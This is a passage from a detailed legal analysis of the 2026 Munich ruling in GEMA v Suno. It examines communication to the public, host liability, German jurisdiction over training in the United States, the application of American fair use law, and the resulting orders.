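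Suno also lets users upload sample recordings, a feature GEMA did not use. If someone uploaded Alphaville's recording and asked for a new version, the melody could come entirely from the upload, even if Suno had never trained its model on the song. The court's main reason for holding Suno responsible would then not apply, and the comparison with a radio recorder would be much closer. Suno might still be indirectly responsible for offering a service that turns recordings into new versions, and its restrictions on uploads could then matter.

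The ruling doesn't cover what users later do with their songs either. Suno lets paying subscribers use the songs they generate commercially, but it cannot grant them rights in "Forever Young" that it does not have.

### Why did one claim fail and the other succeed?

The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available but accepted its alternative claim of communication to the public. Some early summaries report that the first claim succeeded. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) correctly reports that the outputs infringed an "unnamed right to communication to the public".

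The right is called "unnamed" because the German Copyright Act lists several forms of communication to the public, including making available, but the list is not exhaustive. German courts recognise an additional right where the EU right covers more than the listed forms. GEMA could therefore lose on making available and still win on the unnamed right.

Making a song available, in the legal sense, requires that users can access it at a time of their choosing. The court held that GEMA had not proved this, because users might need to enter the same prompt up to 176 times. That reasoning is stronger for "Atemlos" than for "Mambo No. 5". A free account allows ten recordings a day, or five prompts, so the 176 prompts for "Atemlos" would take more than five weeks. "Mambo No. 5" took four prompts, which a user could enter in one day, and the generator produces results for each within seconds.

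The judges nevertheless applied the highest figure to all six songs. Their conclusion is easier to defend on the burden of proof, because GEMA had submitted only one successful recording per song and so had not shown that four prompts would usually be enough even for "Mambo No. 5".

Communication to the public requires an act of communication and a public. The judges held that making access possible is an act of communication, even if no one uses that access. Suno's users were numerous enough to be a public because anyone with internet access can register. They were also a new public, one the composers had not taken into account when allowing their songs to appear elsewhere.

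Unreliable access can in principle defeat the first claim but not the second. If a radio station plays songs in random order, listeners cannot choose when to hear "Forever Young", but the station still communicates the song to the public by playing it. Similarly, one user of Suno's generator may fail to get the song while others succeed.

The comparison with a radio station works less well for the mere offer of the model. A station communicates only the songs it broadcasts, whereas the court held that Suno had communicated the songs before anyone retrieved them. The court relied here on the right to make works available online, under Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty. It also wrote that Suno holds the songs ready for retrieval, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that users cannot reliably retrieve them when they want. A higher court could remove this tension by accepting both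 claims or by requiring more reliable access for both.

Suno also objected to the claim about the outputs because each recording goes to the user who requested it, and other people cannot find it unless that user shares it. In response, the court cited the service's total number of visitors. Few of them would have entered the lyrics of these six songs, so the figure is poor evidence that many people heard the recordings. It is more relevant under the court's reading of EU law, which counts the people who could gain access.

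### The copies made during playback

The edge servers in Germany hold a copy of each song while the generator is still producing it, so that playback can start immediately. The user's device keeps another copy in its working memory during playback. The court counted both copies as reproductions and held Suno responsible for them.

Suno relied on section 44a of the German Copyright Act, which permits some temporary copies, such as those a browser makes to display a web page. Such a copy must be a transient or incidental part of a technical process and have no economic significance of its own. It must also serve either an intermediary's transmission between other people or a lawful use of the work. Suno said it deletes the copies on the edge servers after a few minutes and that users need the temporary copies to listen to their songs.

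GEMA disputed that the copies were only temporary. The judges did not rule on this point, because they found that the exception failed on two other grounds.

First, the judges held that the copies had independent economic significance, because immediate playback helps Suno keep customers and increase its profits. Suno had said that users of online services expect fast access. This ground is debatable, because Suno sells the song and the temporary copy only delivers it sooner. Streaming services also commonly store part of a recording in advance so that it plays smoothly.

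Second, the copies did not serve a permitted purpose. Suno was not an intermediary transmitting material between other people. The use was also unlawful, because Suno had obtained the songs by circumventing YouTube's cipher and the outputs infringed the right of communication to the public. This ground is stronger, because an exception for lawful listening can hardly cover an infringing recording.

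### Why did the protection for hosts not apply?

Suno also invoked Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Under this article, a company that stores information provided by its users is generally not liable for illegal content until it knows about the content and fails to remove it. This rule would have suited Suno because it had a takedown procedure. (The machine translation of the judgment calls the act the "Data Protection Act".)

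The court did not decide whether the protection applies to injunctions. It held that Suno could not rely on it in any case, because the protection covers only other people's information, and only when the host's role is neutral and passive. GEMA's staff had provided lyrics, titles and styles, but Suno's model had generated the music, so the judges treated the recordings as Suno's own information.

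Suno also runs a service where users can share their songs, and it argued that only this service could communicate the outputs to the public. GEMA replied that it was suing over the generation of the songs, not their later publication. The ruling therefore does not decide whether Suno is a host when users publish songs on that service. Suno would have a better case for being a host if a user uploaded a recording they had made elsewhere than if Suno's own model had generated it.

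### The ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Two months earlier, in a case outside copyright, another chamber of the same court had also treated AI output as the operator's own content. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results (case 26 O 869/26). The summaries had falsely linked two related publishing companies to scams and "subscription traps".

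Google's defence resembled Suno's. Google said its search engine automatically displays other people's information in response to a query, so it should be liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. It also said the disputed text no longer appeared.

According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the judges stressed that the AI had written a continuous text in its own words, drawn connections that were not in the sources, and given readers advice. An average user would take this as an answer from Google. The judges also thought removing one text was not enough, because the AI could generate similar claims again. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the judges also reasoned that treating the summaries like ordinary search results would leave victims of false claims without a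 remedy.

The judges in Suno's case cited the Google ruling only on whether the protection for hosts applies to injunctions. Google's text departed from its sources, whereas Suno's recordings stayed too close to theirs, but in both cases the court held the company responsible because its system had determined the content.

The query in the Google case was also more leading than any of GEMA's prompts. It combined a company's name with the German word for "scam", and the court still held Google responsible. However, Google's autocomplete had suggested that word, so the ruling offers little guidance on situations where users steer an AI on their own initiative. It may also be overturned, since Google has announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

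A Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews on 1 June 2026, in a trade mark case that SKW Schwarz also describes. The summaries mentioned branded perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was not using the trade marks in its own advertising, because the text reflected the search results and linked each statement to one of them. That reasoning would be little help to Suno, because its generator gives users a finished recording with no link to any source.

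## How could a German court rule on training done in the United States?

Munich Regional Court I held that it had jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the claim, even though Suno trained its model entirely in the United States. The court also had to decide which country's law applied. A court can apply foreign law, and this one held that American copyright law governed the training. American courts would decide separately whether its order can be enforced in the United States.

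On the day of the ruling, *Throwing comity to the wind* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, objected that countries normally leave conduct abroad to the courts of the country where it happened. This restraint is part of comity, the respect that countries show for each other's laws and courts. The post cited the EU's own argument in *Abitron v. Hetronic*, an American trade mark case about whether American law covers sales abroad. The Munich court, however, applied American law to copying in America, so the objection is about jurisdiction, meaning whether a German court should have decided the case, rather than about which country's law applies.

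### A rule for travelling event organisers

No treaty settles whether German courts can hear a copyright claim against an American company, and the EU's main regulation on jurisdiction does not apply to Suno because it is based outside the EU. German courts therefore use their domestic rules on local jurisdiction, which determine, for example, whether a case belongs in Munich or Hamburg. If those rules give a German court local jurisdiction, it generally has international jurisdiction too, a principle German lawyers call double functionality.

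The ordinary rule, section 32 of the Code of Civil Procedure, lets a claimant sue where a wrongful act took place. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that this would have limited the Munich court to infringements in Germany. GEMA instead relied on section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act. Its first paragraph requires a collecting society to sue either where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. Its second paragraph lets the society bring all its claims before one court if different courts have jurisdiction over several disputes with the same infringer.

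The court applied these rules in four steps:

1. GEMA alleged that Suno offers its generator, which produces infringing songs, throughout Germany. A plausible allegation was enough to give the Munich court jurisdiction over the German claims, and Suno did not contest this.
2. GEMA also alleged infringements in the United States, where Suno had copied the songs for training.
3. Because both sets of claims were against Suno, section 131(2) allowed GEMA to combine them, even though the infringements were of different kinds.
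4. Under double functionality, section 131(2) applies across national borders as well as between German cities.

The rule dates from a reform proposed in 1962. Berlin courts had let the collecting society sue where it was based over unauthorised performances of music, which put event organisers at a disadvantage. The reform moved these cases to the place of infringement. It also let the society combine claims, so that suing would not become too difficult. The official explanation gave the example of an organiser who travels from place to place and infringes copyright repeatedly. The Collecting Societies Act, which replaced the earlier law in 2016, kept the rule with only an editorial change.

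(Transnational Litigation Blog wrongly gives the collecting society's seat as one of the two places where it can sue. The reform was meant to end exactly that.)

### Suno's objections

Suno argued that section 131(2) only lets a collecting society choose between courts that already have international jurisdiction. The judges found no such condition in the text, and no requirement that every infringement take place in Germany. However, at least one infringement must take place there, or no German court would have jurisdiction.

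Section 131(2) is less clear than this suggests. It applies when several courts have jurisdiction under section 131(1), but a German statute cannot give jurisdiction to a court in Massachusetts, so the Munich court had to treat the American place of infringement as if section 131(1) covered it. Tobias Lutzi, whose March 2026 post on Conflict of Laws the judges cited, thought the provision was clearly meant to allocate cases within Germany but that its wording did not seem to exclude an international reading.

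Suno also relied on the history of the rule. The judges replied that parliament had chosen abstract wording, and cited a 1969 decision of the Bundesgerichtshof to show that the rule is not limited to travelling organisers. This answers only part of the objection, because a rule can cover infringers who do not travel and still apply only within Germany. An organiser sued in Munich over a concert in Hamburg faces the same law in either city, whereas Suno had to defend its American conduct in a foreign legal system. The history supports Suno's position, although German courts have given international effect to other domestic rules, including one on insurance contracts.

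Suno next objected that this reading violated international law. The court distinguished a state's powers to make rules, decide cases and enforce judgments. Only enforcement is strictly limited to the state's territory. For the other two, a genuine link to the state is enough, such as an effect within its territory, harm to its citizens or a threat to its important interests.

The judges based the link to Germany on the protective principle, because section 131 helps collecting societies enforce the rights of many authors. This is a weak choice, since states typically invoke that principle against threats such as espionage or counterfeit currency. The effects within Germany would have been a more natural link, as Suno offered the trained model to users there.

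The court also rejected an argument based on the principle that the law of the country for which protection is sought governs copyright claims. The judges pointed out that this principle determines which law applies, not which court can hear the case. (The machine translation calls it the "territoriality principle", but LG München I has *Schutzlandprinzip*, the principle of the country of protection.)

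Finally, Suno argued that courts should narrowly interpret exceptions to a defendant's right to be sued at home. The judges said that the decisions Suno cited contain no such principle. They were wrong about at least one, the EU Court of Justice's 1988 decision in *Kalfelis*, in which the court said that such exceptions must be interpreted narrowly. However, *Kalfelis* did not bind the Munich court on section 131, because it concerned a European convention that does not govern a suit against an American company.

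### Did the case have enough links to Germany?

The Bundesgerichtshof requires a sufficient connection to Germany under section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows claimants to sue a foreign defendant that has property in Germany. In case section 131 required one too, the court noted that GEMA is based in Germany, that most of the composers are German, and that the German and American infringements are closely related.

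Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unconvincing. It argues that a claimant's seat is generally irrelevant to international jurisdiction, and that the composers' nationality should not matter because the claim concerned rights under American law. It adds that the court did not treat German and non-German composers differently. The reliance on GEMA's seat is also hard to reconcile with a reform that stopped the society from suing in the courts where it is based.

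The third link, which Freshfields does not discuss, is stronger. Suno used the American copies to train the model it later offered in Germany, so both sets of claims involved the same songs and much of the same evidence. That makes a joint trial convenient, but an American court could also have heard evidence about the training.

### Who can sue this way?

Only collecting societies can use section 131. Reed Smith notes that this excludes music publishers and record labels. It also excludes individual composers. They would all need another basis for suing in Germany over training in the United States, such as section 23, which applies if the company has property in Germany and the case has sufficient links to the country.

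Lutzi called the resulting jurisdiction "clearly exorbitant", but thought that the special position of collecting societies might justify it. German law regulates them closely and requires them to grant licences on appropriate terms. The Munich judges cited Lutzi's post for this justification but did not mention the criticism. They added that GEMA could not give everyone access to German courts by suing on their behalf, because it would need a legitimate interest of its own in each case. They found that it had such an interest in the two Alphaville songs because the composers who authorised it to sue were already members.

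The justification explains why a collecting society might deserve an easier way to sue, but not why the infringer should have to answer in Germany for what it did in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog attributes the rule to Germany's general tendency to protect authors and compares it with a French rule that helps composers of music for films and other audiovisual works. Other countries may not share that approach, and negotiators at the Hague Conference, which drafts treaties on cross-border disputes, have had major disagreements over jurisdiction in intellectual property cases.

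The route would not work against a company that trained its model abroad and kept both the model and its service out of Germany, because a collecting society would have no German infringement to base its case on. But a plausible allegation is enough for jurisdiction, so the court would probably keep jurisdiction over the American claim even if GEMA eventually lost its German ones.

### Why did American law apply?

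Article 8 of the Rome II regulation applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. German law therefore applied to the infringements in Germany, and American law applied to the training, for which GEMA sought protection in the United States. The rule is the same for all countries, so it can require a court to apply the law of a country outside the EU. Freshfields criticises the court on jurisdiction but accepts this part of its reasoning.

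American law did not govern every part of the claim, however. The judges divided it up as follows:

| Issue | Law the court applied |
|---|---|
| Whether the training infringed copyright, and whether fair use excused it | American |
| Whether GEMA could get an injunction and damages | American |
| Who had to prove the effect on the market | American |
| Whether the composers' agreements gave GEMA the rights | German, which governs those contracts |
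| Whether the evidence showed memorisation | German rules of procedure |
| Whether Suno had to disclose its revenue | American in principle, with a German rule filling a gap |

Suno wanted GEMA to disclose royalty figures under a German rule on evidence, but the court held that the law governing the claim also governs the burden of proof. The court did reuse its finding from the German part of the case that the model had memorised the songs.

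The disclosure order required the most creative reasoning. In the United States, a claimant obtains an opponent's financial records through discovery, a pretrial procedure. German courts have no equivalent, but German copyright law gives claimants a right to information. Under American copyright law and German procedure, GEMA would therefore have had neither discovery nor a right to information, although either country would have let it obtain the figures in a purely domestic case. The court closed this gap by extending a German good-faith rule by analogy.

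### How did the judges establish American law?

Under section 293 of the Code of Civil Procedure, German judges must determine the applicable foreign law, including how that country's courts apply it. They can commission an expert or do the research themselves. Lutzi had thought the court might order expert evidence before ruling on the training. Suno asked for an expert, but the judges refused.

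The judges used the US Copyright Act, American decisions submitted by the parties, and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. They also cited the standard American reference works *Nimmer on Copyright* and *Goldstein on Copyright*. Where American practice offered no answer, they considered themselves entitled and obliged to interpret US law themselves. This mattered because, according to Suno, only two American decisions had addressed fair use in the training of generative models.

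Suno also doubted that a German court could apply equity, the American principles that give judges discretion over injunctions. The court replied that German law has similar principles of fairness. Since 2021, for example, German patent law has expressly ruled out injunctions that would cause disproportionate hardship.

Transnational Litigation Blog counts 31 pages on American law in the 137-page judgment and credits the court with "a solid understanding" of it. But Freshfields thinks the lack of an expert may have harmed the analysis of fair use, which the firm calls notoriously difficult. The judges could read statutes and decisions without help, but predicting how American judges would resolve an unsettled question is harder. An independent expert could have tested the court's reading against competing American views.

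### Would an American court enforce the order?

In *GEMA v Suno*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, Andres Guadamuz (2026) thought the court's fair use argument was well made but could not see an American court enforcing the ruling. This was an early reaction, and Guadamuz had not yet worked through the jurisdiction question in detail.

The first obstacle to enforcing the ruling in the United States is the type of order. The United States has no treaty with Germany on enforcing court judgments, and state law largely governs the matter. Massachusetts, where Suno is based, and many other states have statutes on foreign judgments that award money. But the Munich court has not yet set any damages. Apart from the costs of the case, it awarded GEMA only €5,049.70 plus interest for legal fees from before the suit. The statutes do not cover injunctions or fines. An American court can enforce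 a foreign injunction out of comity, but it does not have to.

An American judge would also ask whether the German proceedings were fair. Suno would struggle to show they were unfair, because it took part fully and submitted its own expert reports. It would have a better argument on jurisdiction. American courts generally require a connection between a claim and the defendant's activities in the place where it is sued, unless the defendant is at home there or has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Suno could argue that its training in the United States had no such connection to Germany. GEMA could answer that the training produced the model Suno offered there.

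Public policy could be another obstacle. In 2007 a federal appeals court in New York considered a French judgment against a website that had published photographs of fashion shows (*Louis Feraud v. Viewfinder*). It told the lower court to examine whether the publication would have been fair use before deciding whether to enforce the judgment. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California rejected a similar objection to a French judgment over photographs of Picasso's works, after finding that the use was not fair (*De Fontbrune v. Wofsy*).

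Suno could therefore ask an American court to examine fair use again. The Munich judges had already considered that defence, unlike the judges in the French cases. But an American judge who thought the training was lawful would be unlikely to prohibit it just because a German court had read American law differently.

GEMA can seek enforcement in Germany without an American court's help. German courts can fine Suno for violating the order, including in the United States, but the fines could be difficult to collect if Suno has few assets in Germany.

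## Why did the court reject fair use under American law?

Munich Regional Court I rejected the fair use defence mainly because Suno's generator had produced close versions of the six songs. The judges accepted that training a music generator can be fair use, but held that all four factors weighed against Suno in this case. Two American judges had ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but no one had presented similar outputs to them.

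The copying was easy to establish because Suno had downloaded the songs, converted the files and made backups. Each of these steps is a reproduction under American law, even if nobody can listen to the resulting file. The judges did not decide whether the model's parameters are also copies under American law, and considered memorisation only as a fact relevant to fair use.

### The two American rulings Suno relied on

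In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the chatbot Claude for copying their books. Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco assessed each kind of copying separately. He held that copying books to train the model was fair use because generating new text was a highly transformative purpose. He also held that scanning purchased books for an internal library was fair use, since the scans replaced the paper copies and stayed within the company, but that downloading pirated books for that library was not fair use.

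Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised books. But the authors did not allege that users had received infringing text, and Anthropic had software to prevent it. If users had seen such text, Alsup wrote, "Authors would have a different case".

Alsup's ruling on the pirated books led to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026). The court approved it on 20 July 2026, eleven days before the Munich ruling. The settlement makes it unlikely that an appeal court will review his decision on training.

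In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, also found the use highly transformative, because Llama can perform many tasks, while the books are meant to entertain or educate. Even prompts designed to extract training text produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books.

Chhabria nevertheless thought that training on protected works without permission would often be unlawful, because AI could flood the market with competing works. The thirteen authors lost because they had no evidence of this. Chhabria wrote that they "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor", the effect on the market (quoted in Sookman, 2025).

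The Munich judges distinguished both cases by their outputs, since Suno's generator had produced recognisable versions of the songs. The law firm Bristows mentions a second difference, that the American authors had not established harm to their market.

### Did Suno use the songs for a new purpose?

Under the first factor, a court considers why the defendant copied the work and whether the use was commercial. The Munich judges relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court's most recent decision on fair use. Andy Warhol had made portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one of them to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and the portrait served much the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation was paid for the licence.

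Since *Warhol*, someone who uses a work commercially and for much the same purpose as the original usually needs some other justification for copying it. A parodist, for example, has to copy part of a song to make fun of it.

Suno argued that it had copied the recordings only to extract information about musical style and structure, not to let people hear the originals, and that infringing outputs, if any, were extremely rare. Munich Regional Court I replied that the objective purpose of the use matters, not the company's intention. People listen to Suno's versions for the same reason they listen to the original songs. American courts had allowed search engines to show small previews of photographs, but those previews direct people to the websites with the originals, which Suno's recordings do not.

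The court found no other justification, because the outputs were not parodies, Suno sells subscriptions, and Suno had not explained why it needed these six songs in particular.

Suno could answer that the judges looked at the wrong use. *Warhol* requires a court to examine the specific use the claimant says is infringing. GEMA's American claim concerned the copying for training, which Suno did to build a generator that can make new songs. The judges accepted that this purpose can be transformative, but they determined the purpose of the training copies from six recordings.

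The judges were also inconsistent about the role of those recordings. Suno argued that the recordings could not infringe because GEMA, which represents the composers, had requested them. The judges replied that GEMA was not suing over the recordings under American law and that they "merely serve as evidence" (in translation) of the earlier copying. Yet the main reason the court gave for rejecting fair use was its finding that the recordings infringed.

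The American rulings give the court only partial support on this point. Alsup said that the authors could bring a different case if the outputs ever became infringing. He may have meant only that they could sue over the outputs, in which case the training could still be fair use. Chhabria contrasted Llama with a model "designed to be used to create work substantially similar" to its training data, but Suno says it designed its generator to create new music.

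However, Chhabria also contrasted Llama with models that create competing works without close similarity to the originals. Suno fits that description well, because its model was trained on music and produces only music, for much the same listeners, whereas Llama can write computer code or summarise an email. The Munich judges quoted Chhabria's passage but based their decision on the similar outputs. An American judge could therefore reach the same result on the first factor for a different reason, which would affect far more than the six songs in this case.

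Filters could matter more under American law than under German law. The Munich court reads German law to mean that a song in the parameters is an infringing copy whether or not a user can retrieve it. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised books and still found the training fair. If Suno could show that its filters reliably stop close versions of songs from reaching users, much of the court's argument under American law would not apply to future versions of the generator.

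### Did bypassing YouTube's cipher count against Suno?

The judges also held that Suno had acted in bad faith by circumventing the rolling cipher, in breach of section 1201 of the US Copyright Act. They gave this significant weight under the first factor, but did not treat it as automatically ruling out fair use.

American judges disagree about whether bad faith matters. The Munich court relied on *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which a magazine published extracts from former President Gerald Ford's memoirs using a manuscript it knew was stolen. The Supreme Court counted this against the magazine. Alsup took a similarly strict view of pirated books, although that ruling concerned the copies Anthropic kept in its library. Chhabria thought that illegal downloading did not rule out fair use, because the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying was lawful.

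The Munich judges described the Supreme Court's position on bad faith as clear, which overstates it. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court called scepticism about the role of bad faith "justifiable" but did not settle the question. The Munich court cited that decision only on other points.

Whether Suno breached section 1201 is a separate question. The section prohibits people from circumventing access controls, which regulate who can reach a work. For copy controls, it prohibits only supplying tools to circumvent them, so someone who gets past one does not breach the section. Suno argued that the cipher is only a copy control because it does not stop anyone from listening.

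Munich Regional Court I rejected this argument. It reasoned that an access control need not block all access and that one measure can control both access and copying. It also cited three American decisions that had treated YouTube's cipher as an access control. Those decisions are weaker support than they appear. In *Yout v. RIAA*, the judge ruled on the parties' written claims before any evidence about the cipher was presented, and *UMG v. Kurbanov* was a default judgment against a defendant who had stopped taking part in the case.

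Eighteen days after the Munich ruling, an American judge considered the same argument from Suno. Universal and Sony, which are suing the company in Massachusetts over their sound recordings, wanted to add a claim under section 1201. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, allowed the claim but left open whether the cipher controls access. Neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court for Massachusetts had interpreted the provision, so Judge F. Dennis Saylor took three principles from courts elsewhere:

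- A measure can control access even if many people have authorised access. Film studios encrypt DVDs so that licensed players can show them. A company that decrypted the discs with other software circumvented an access control, although it could have watched the films on a licensed player.
- A measure does not control access if another way to the work is open. A lock on the back door does not control access to a house with no lock on the front door.
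- Someone who uses the authorised process without permission does not circumvent it. In one case, a company had entered a website with somebody else's password.

The answer therefore depends on how YouTube's player works. If the player has to get through the cipher to play a song, the cipher resembles the encryption on a DVD. If the player can reach the song without encountering the cipher, Suno has a good argument that access to the song was not restricted. Saylor thought the first possibility was a reasonable inference from the record companies' description, but wanted evidence. He also wanted to know whether Suno's downloading tools, YT-DL and YT-DLP, use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between.

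The Munich court treated the question about the cipher as settled, although the American judge considered it open. The Munich court may well prove right, and a mistake on this point would not by itself change the fair use result, because the court held that the first factor weighed against Suno even without the circumvention.

### The nature of the songs and the amount copied

The second factor is the kind of work copied, and fair use is harder to establish for creative works than for factual ones. Suno pointed out that the songs had already been published and compared its training with Google Books, for which Google scanned whole books to make them searchable. The judges replied that copying an unpublished work is almost never fair, but that prior publication does little to support a fair use defense. They also said that Google's search technology worked independently of the books' creative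 content, whereas Suno's outputs contained the songs' creative elements.

This finding is sound but carries little weight. Alsup and Chhabria both decided the second factor in favour of the authors and still ruled for the AI companies.

For the third factor, a court considers how much of the work the defendant copied and whether that amount was reasonable for the purpose. Copying a whole work can be fair if the copy is only an intermediate step that the public never sees. For example, software companies have lawfully copied entire programs to learn how to make their own products compatible with them.

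Suno argued that training required complete recordings. The judges rejected this for two reasons. First, the copying had not remained an internal step, because protected parts of the songs reappeared in the outputs. They contrasted this with Google Books, which showed at most three short extracts for each search term and permanently blocked parts of every book. The American appeal judges in that case had said that showing a coherent block amounting to 16 per cent of a book would raise "a very different question".

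The court's second reason was that Suno had explained why it needed complete recordings in general, but not why it needed these six. Hardly any developer could meet that standard, because a model trained on millions of recordings would work about as well without any one of them, just as Google Books would be useful without any particular novel. Chhabria had accepted that Meta reasonably needed to copy entire books because models perform better when trained on high-quality text, and he did not require a separate reason for each book.

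The first reason is stronger, though it makes the third factor depend on the same outputs as the first factor. If an American court decided that the six recordings are weak evidence of the purpose of the training, two of the German court's four findings would be in doubt.

### Did the copying harm the market for the songs?

The fourth factor is the use's effect on the actual or potential market for the original. A court considers the defendant's conduct and what would happen if such conduct became widespread. GEMA defined the market as music that people listen to for entertainment, including streaming, downloads, radio and television.

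Suno argued that GEMA had not proved that anyone listened to the AI versions instead of the originals. Munich Regional Court I held that fair use is a defence, so Suno had to prove that its copying did not harm the market. The judges found that close versions of a song can replace it, because even users with free accounts can play, save and publish them. They also cited YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno.

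Such versions could plausibly harm composers. A musician who releases a cover normally has to pay to use the composition, so a free AI cover can cost the composer income even if nobody would mistake it for the original recording. But the court had little evidence of how large this effect was.

The court relied instead on the size of Suno's audience. It reasoned that with 2.2 million visitors in a month, even one close copy in 176 prompts would matter. At that rate, 12,500 prompts would produce a close copy if every visitor entered the lyrics of "Atemlos" once, and about 57 would if only 10,000 visitors did. The judges did not know the real rate or how many people enter the lyrics of famous songs.

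The rule about widespread conduct supports the court's conclusion better than these figures do. If every music service could offer free versions of famous songs without a licence, composers would probably lose a substantial part of their income, so the number of close copies Suno itself produced matters less.

GEMA also submitted a post by an investor in Suno, who wrote that she now listened to most of her music on Suno because she was fed up with a streaming service. The post is evidence that Suno competes with recorded music in general, but not that anyone uses it to hear a version of "Daddy Cool". Alsup required harm to the market for the particular work, while Chhabria thought that general competition from a flood of works could be enough. The Munich court did not have to choose between these views because it based its finding on direct replacement of the songs.

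The court was right that the burden of proof lay with Suno. Meta had the same burden in *Kadrey*, but it submitted evidence that it had not harmed the market for the plaintiffs' books, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Suno could presumably have used its own records to show how often people entered the lyrics of these songs, but it argued mainly that its outputs were not similar to the songs and took many prompts to produce.

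The procedure did, however, put Suno at a disadvantage, because Suno bore the American burden of proof without American discovery, which could have shown whether GEMA's income from the songs had fallen. When GEMA lacked similar evidence about Suno's revenue, the court used German law to fill the gap, but it did not consider doing the same for Suno.

In the record companies' case in Massachusetts, for example, Suno wants to use discovery to question Apple about its talks with the labels and its data on streaming fraud, which Suno considers relevant to market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026).

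Finally, Suno argued that the public benefit of its generator outweighed any harm. The judges answered that not all models memorise their training data and that developers can pay for licences. They quoted Chhabria, who had called it "nonsense" to suggest that requiring permission would stop the development of language models.

### What have American courts decided since?

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair use defence by the legal search company ROSS Intelligence. This was the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS had trained a search tool with material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, and the court held that Westlaw's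 are protected by copyright.

In the ROSS case, the company's tool answered questions by showing users court opinions, which are free of copyright, rather than Westlaw's headnotes, so its outputs did not resemble the training material. The trial judge still found that the use was not transformative because ROSS was building a product to compete with Westlaw, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains. A similar argument against Suno would not require showing that its outputs closely copy songs. But the Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, and its decisions do not bind courts in Massachusetts.

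American commentators disagree about the ROSS case. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, predicts that it will hurt companies like Suno. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Legal scholar Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) had already criticised the trial judge for barely explaining why ROSS's copying differed from internal copying that earlier courts had allowed, such as Google's scanning of books.

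Much of this criticism would also apply to a ruling against Suno based only on competition. It does not apply to the Munich court's narrower reasoning, because in the cases Sag cites the public did not receive substitutes for the copied works.

No American court has yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. The main case, in Massachusetts, began in June 2024 and covers 560 recordings. Suno told the record companies in May 2025 that it had downloaded its training audio from YouTube. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that Judge Saylor refused to let the companies add another 61,026 recordings to the case. They responded on 18 September 2026 with a second suit over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new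 models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that this suit also covers Suno's newer v6 models, which the companies say Suno trained indirectly on unlicensed music.

The Munich court's reasoning would be hard to apply to these suits because the suits concern recordings, not compositions. Under American law, the owner of a recording cannot object to a new recording that merely imitates its sound. An output with the melody of "Forever Young" could therefore infringe the composers' rights without infringing the record company's. The record companies instead rely partly on market dilution, the theory that a mass of AI songs reduces the value of existing music. Chhabria supported that theory in *Kadrey*, but Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz* goes against it.

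Two other disputes are closer to GEMA's. In one, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, including lyrics in Claude's answers. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic says that its training was fair use and that users cause any such outputs. Suno made the same two arguments in Munich.

Independent artists have also brought a proposed class action against Suno, and Saylor has allowed its claims about outputs and stream ripping to proceed. In a footnote quoted by Music Business Worldwide, he distinguished whether the artists can now generate infringing outputs themselves from whether Suno has ever used its tool to do so. GEMA's six recordings bear only on the first question, because GEMA's own team requested them.

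On 30 October 2026 Suno asked Saylor to pause the record companies' second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that the deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial is 22 June 2027, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half of that year.

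## What must Suno do, and what could it cost?

The only sum LG München I has set so far is €5,049.70 plus interest, for GEMA's legal fees from before the suit. Suno's larger costs are still unknown, because the amount of damages it will owe is undecided and it must either change its generator or buy a licence.

### The orders

| What Suno must do | Songs | Security GEMA needs for early enforcement |
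|---|---|---|
| Stop copying the songs in the United States to train a model | 6 | €150,000 |
| Stop storing the songs in a model in Germany | 6 | €150,000 |
| Stop communicating the songs to the public by offering the model or generator in Germany | 6 | €150,000 |
| Stop reproducing altered versions and communicating them to the public | 6 | €150,000 |
| Disclose its uses of the songs and its revenue, and compensate GEMA | 4 | €70,000 |
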